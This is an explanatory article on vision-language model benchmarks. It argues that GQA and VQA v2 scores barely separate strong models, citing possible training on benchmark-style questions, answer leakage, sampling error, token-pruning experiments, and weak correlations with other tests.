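Training on GQA's style of question probably explains why LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B both score about 62% on GQA but are 14 to 15 points apart on MMBench. *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation*, by Lu, Srivastava and colleagues, reports that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VQA v2 and GQA. That training would have raised LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, to Qwen2-VL's level on GQA without helping it much on MMBench. The explanation is not certain, because Qwen2-VL may have had some of the same training.

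Leakage, where a model has seen the test answers themselves, would narrow the gaps in a similar way. Suppose two models would score 60% and 75% on unseen questions, and both have memorised 40% of the answers. Their scores become:

- 40% + 60% × 0.60 = 76%
- 40% + 60% × 0.75 = 85%

The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. If only the weaker model has memorised answers, it scores 76% against the stronger model's 75% and appears slightly better.

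Some evidence suggests that leakage has happened. One sign is that PaliGemma scored 95.80% on VQA v2 validation questions in experiments by Huang and colleagues. The DatologyAI team lists leakage, misleading clues in the text and sensitivity to the prompt as likely reasons why weaker models beat stronger ones on some questions, but did not test which was right.

VQA v2 and COCO Captions share photographs, which creates a milder form of the problem. A caption such as "a white toilet next to a sink" contains the answer to a VQA v2 question about the photograph, though not the question itself.

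### When a one-point gap means something

Two models can also differ by chance, because a test is only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. GQA's balanced test-dev split has 12,578 questions about 398 photographs. For a model that scores 62%, the standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 12,578) = 0.43 points

About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors, or roughly 0.85 points, of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

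Comparing two models is slightly different, because they answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores. McNemar's test, the standard method for this comparison, therefore uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If there are 2,516 of these, a fifth of the total, the standard error of the gap is about √2,516 / 12,578, or 0.40 points. The gap then has to exceed 0.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

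This is still too optimistic, because the questions are not independent. GQA has about 32 test-dev questions per photograph, and a model that mistakes a boat for a car may fail several of them at once. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per photograph and ρ is 0 if results on the same photograph are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

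| ρ | Standard error of one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.02 | 0.55 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.05 | 0.69 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.10 | 0.87 points | 1.6 points |

The last column assumes that the models disagree on a fifth of the questions and that their disagreements cluster by photograph as much as their scores do. Anyone with a model's answers can calculate the real ρ. Without that value, a one-point gap on GQA test-dev is borderline and a two-point gap is probably real. A 0.3-point lead doesn't show that one method is better than another unless the two give nearly identical answers.

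Smaller subsets of GQA need larger gaps to tell models apart. With the 3,500 questions used by Guo and colleagues and the same rate of disagreement, a gap must exceed about 1.5 points, even before correcting for shared photographs. The difference between 67.2% and 67.4% in the first table is far too small to rank Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B.

On VQA v2, by contrast, noise does not explain why strong models score alike. The test has 214,354 validation questions, so the standard error of a score of 85% is about 0.08 points, and even a half-point gap is well beyond chance. Strong models get nearly the same number of marks, and a bigger test of the same kind would also give them similar scores.

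The testing procedure can affect a score far more than chance does. Qwen3-VL-8B has two GQA scores, 61% and 70.9%, which differ by about ten points, or more than 12 standard errors on the smaller set of questions.

### How little of the picture the questions need

Very different models also score alike because many questions need only a rough view of the scene. *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning*, a paper on image-token compression, lists the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B with only 32 of its 576 image tokens. With CDPruner, a method for choosing which tokens to keep, the model's VQA v2 score fell from 78.5% to 73.6% and its GQA score from 61.9% to 57.0%. Each score fell by about five points, whereas GQA scores fell by about 30 points when Madaan and colleagues gave models the wrong photograph.

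The remaining tokens may still carry information from the rest of the picture. Shrinking the photograph avoids this problem because it removes detail before the model processes the image. Halving the width and height left a quarter of the tokens, and Liao and colleagues shrank the pictures for Qwen2-VL-7B much further than that. OCRBench tests reading, and ChartQA contains questions about charts.

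| Width and height | Tokens removed | GQA | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | none | 62.3% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 59.2% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| 1/3 | 89% | 55.5% | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| 1/4 | 94% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 12.7% |
| 1/10 | 99% | 43.5% | 13.2% | 12.1% |

With images shrunk to a quarter of their original width, the model kept 84% of its GQA score but only 16% of its ChartQA score. At a tenth of the width, it still scored 43.5% on GQA. The related Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27% when given the wrong photograph, so images that small were probably still useful. A model that can make out finer detail gains little from that ability on a test like GQA.

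Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, took the questions that a model answered correctly with all its image tokens and tested the model on each one ten more times, discarding tokens at random each time. They called a question easy if the model still got it right in at least eight of the ten trials. In most of their settings, more than 80% of the questions from GQA, MMBench and POPE were easy.

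A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a picture has M patches, any one of N patches is enough to answer the question, and the model keeps B patches at random. The chance that at least one useful patch survives is:

1 − C(M − N, B) / C(M, B)

Suppose a model divides an image into 576 patches and keeps 64 of them at random. If only one patch shows the answer, the model keeps it 11% of the time. If ten patches show it, the model keeps at least one of them 70% of the time. For a toilet that covers 36 patches, this rises to 99%, so a method that selects patches carefully can hardly do better than random selection. Real models may need several patches to recognise an object, but the pattern would be similar.

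Most objects people ask about in everyday snapshots are large, but text is small. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, 48% of the questions were hard, meaning the model got them right in at most three of ten trials.

Methods differ less on questions that are easy in this sense. With LLaVA-1.5 and 64 tokens, the best and worst methods were 6.9 points apart on the easy questions, 18.8 on the middle group and 27.6 on the hard ones. Liao and colleagues found smaller differences on GQA with a milder cut of 75%. On the questions that the model got wrong after they shrank the picture, four compression methods scored between 57.7% and 59.3%, compared with 35.0% to 51.2% on ChartQA.

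The overall score can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. When Li and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens to a fifth, 8.85% of results went from right to wrong and 7.76% from wrong to right, so the score barely moved. Some of the new correct answers came from luck, as when the cut removed a detail that had misled the model, and others came from guessing. When LLaVA-1.5 was cut to 196 image tokens, it could get about 45% of its new correct answers from the text alone, counting only answers that stayed correct in every random trial. With 16 tokens, the share rose to 76%.

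### Level on GQA, far apart elsewhere

Guo and colleagues tested 14 open models on GQA and three other sets of questions, giving each model one question at a time. DCI has 1,597 hand-checked questions about 100 detailed photographs. WebUI covers screenshots of web pages, and FinTabNet covers tables from financial documents.

| Model | GQA | DCI | WebUI | FinTabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.4% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 16.2% |
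| Gemma-4-31B | 67.4% | 76.8% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.3% | 65.0% | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.2% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 53.2% | 45.9% | 61.8% | 52.4% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 48.2% | 38.9% | 46.3% | 31.0% |

The first four models are within 1.2 points of one another on GQA, a difference no larger than chance would produce. On FinTabNet, a test on financial tables, their scores range from 16% to 89%. Qwen3-VL-2B does as well on GQA as a model from the same family with 16 times as many parameters, but scores 38 points lower on FinTabNet.

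Reading tables is a different skill, which GQA was not designed to test. DCI is a closer comparison because it also asks short questions about photographs, and Qwen3-VL-2B scores 17 points below Qwen3-VL-32B on it.

We can use the results for all 14 models to calculate how well GQA scores predict scores on the other two tests. The right-hand column leaves out the four models that scored below 60% on GQA.

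| Correlation of GQA with | All 14 models | The ten strongest on GQA |
|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| WebUI | 0.83 | −0.23 |
| FinTabNet | 0.06 | −0.48 |

Across all the models, those that do well on GQA usually do well on the other photographs and on web pages. Among the ten strongest, GQA scores do not predict either. Any test looks less informative when the models are close together, and ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so the negative correlations are not good evidence that GQA ranks models backwards. But someone choosing between two of these ten would learn little from their GQA scores.

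Two older models also scored alike on a different test, TDIUC, which sorts questions about photographs into 12 types. Lu and colleagues found that LLaVA with 13 billion parameters scored 79.07% and LLaVA-NeXT scored 78.91%, a difference that was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. On DVQA, which asks about computer-drawn charts, the same models scored 25% and 74%. LLaVA-NeXT had trained on DVQA, so part of the 49-point gap comes from that training rather than general ability.

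GPT-4o scored 78.30% on TDIUC, 0.77 points below LLaVA, which is a larger gap than chance would explain. But it scored 65% on the charts, 40 points above LLaVA. A model can have a statistically significant lead on a test even when most people would rather use the other model.

### The case for keeping the tests

A model that cannot see properly still scores much lower on these tests. When Liao and colleagues used a method called FastV to remove 99% of Qwen2-VL's image tokens, its GQA score fell by 24 points, to 38.2%. A programming error that stopped the image from reaching the language model would cause a similar drop, which a developer would notice at once.

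These tests also separate weak models from adequate ones, as the correlations for all 14 models show. Ministral-3-3B was 19 points behind the leading group on GQA and also came last on DCI and WebUI. Most of the 27 small models in DatBench probably differ enough for VQA v2 to rank them roughly. The DatologyAI team found that even random subsets of its questions put its models in much the same order as the full set, because the models varied so much in size. The size of VQA v2 helps developers of small models check whether a change worked, since a test with 214,354 questions can detect a half-point improvement that a 1,000-question test would miss.

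After the cleaning and selection, scores on the general questions also correlated well with scores on harder tests. Across 26 of the models, the correlation was 0.90 with charts and 0.76 with mathematics. Some of this agreement comes from the difficult exam questions in the general pool, and some from the mixture of weak and strong models. Still, it suggests that some of the old questions are useful.

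The last argument is that researchers have used the same VQA v2 questions since 2017 and the same GQA questions since 2019, so the scores form a longer record than any newer test can offer. But the record is reliable only where the procedure stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-8B has two GQA scores ten points apart, a gap five times the gain from LXMERT in 2019 to Qwen2-VL in 2024.
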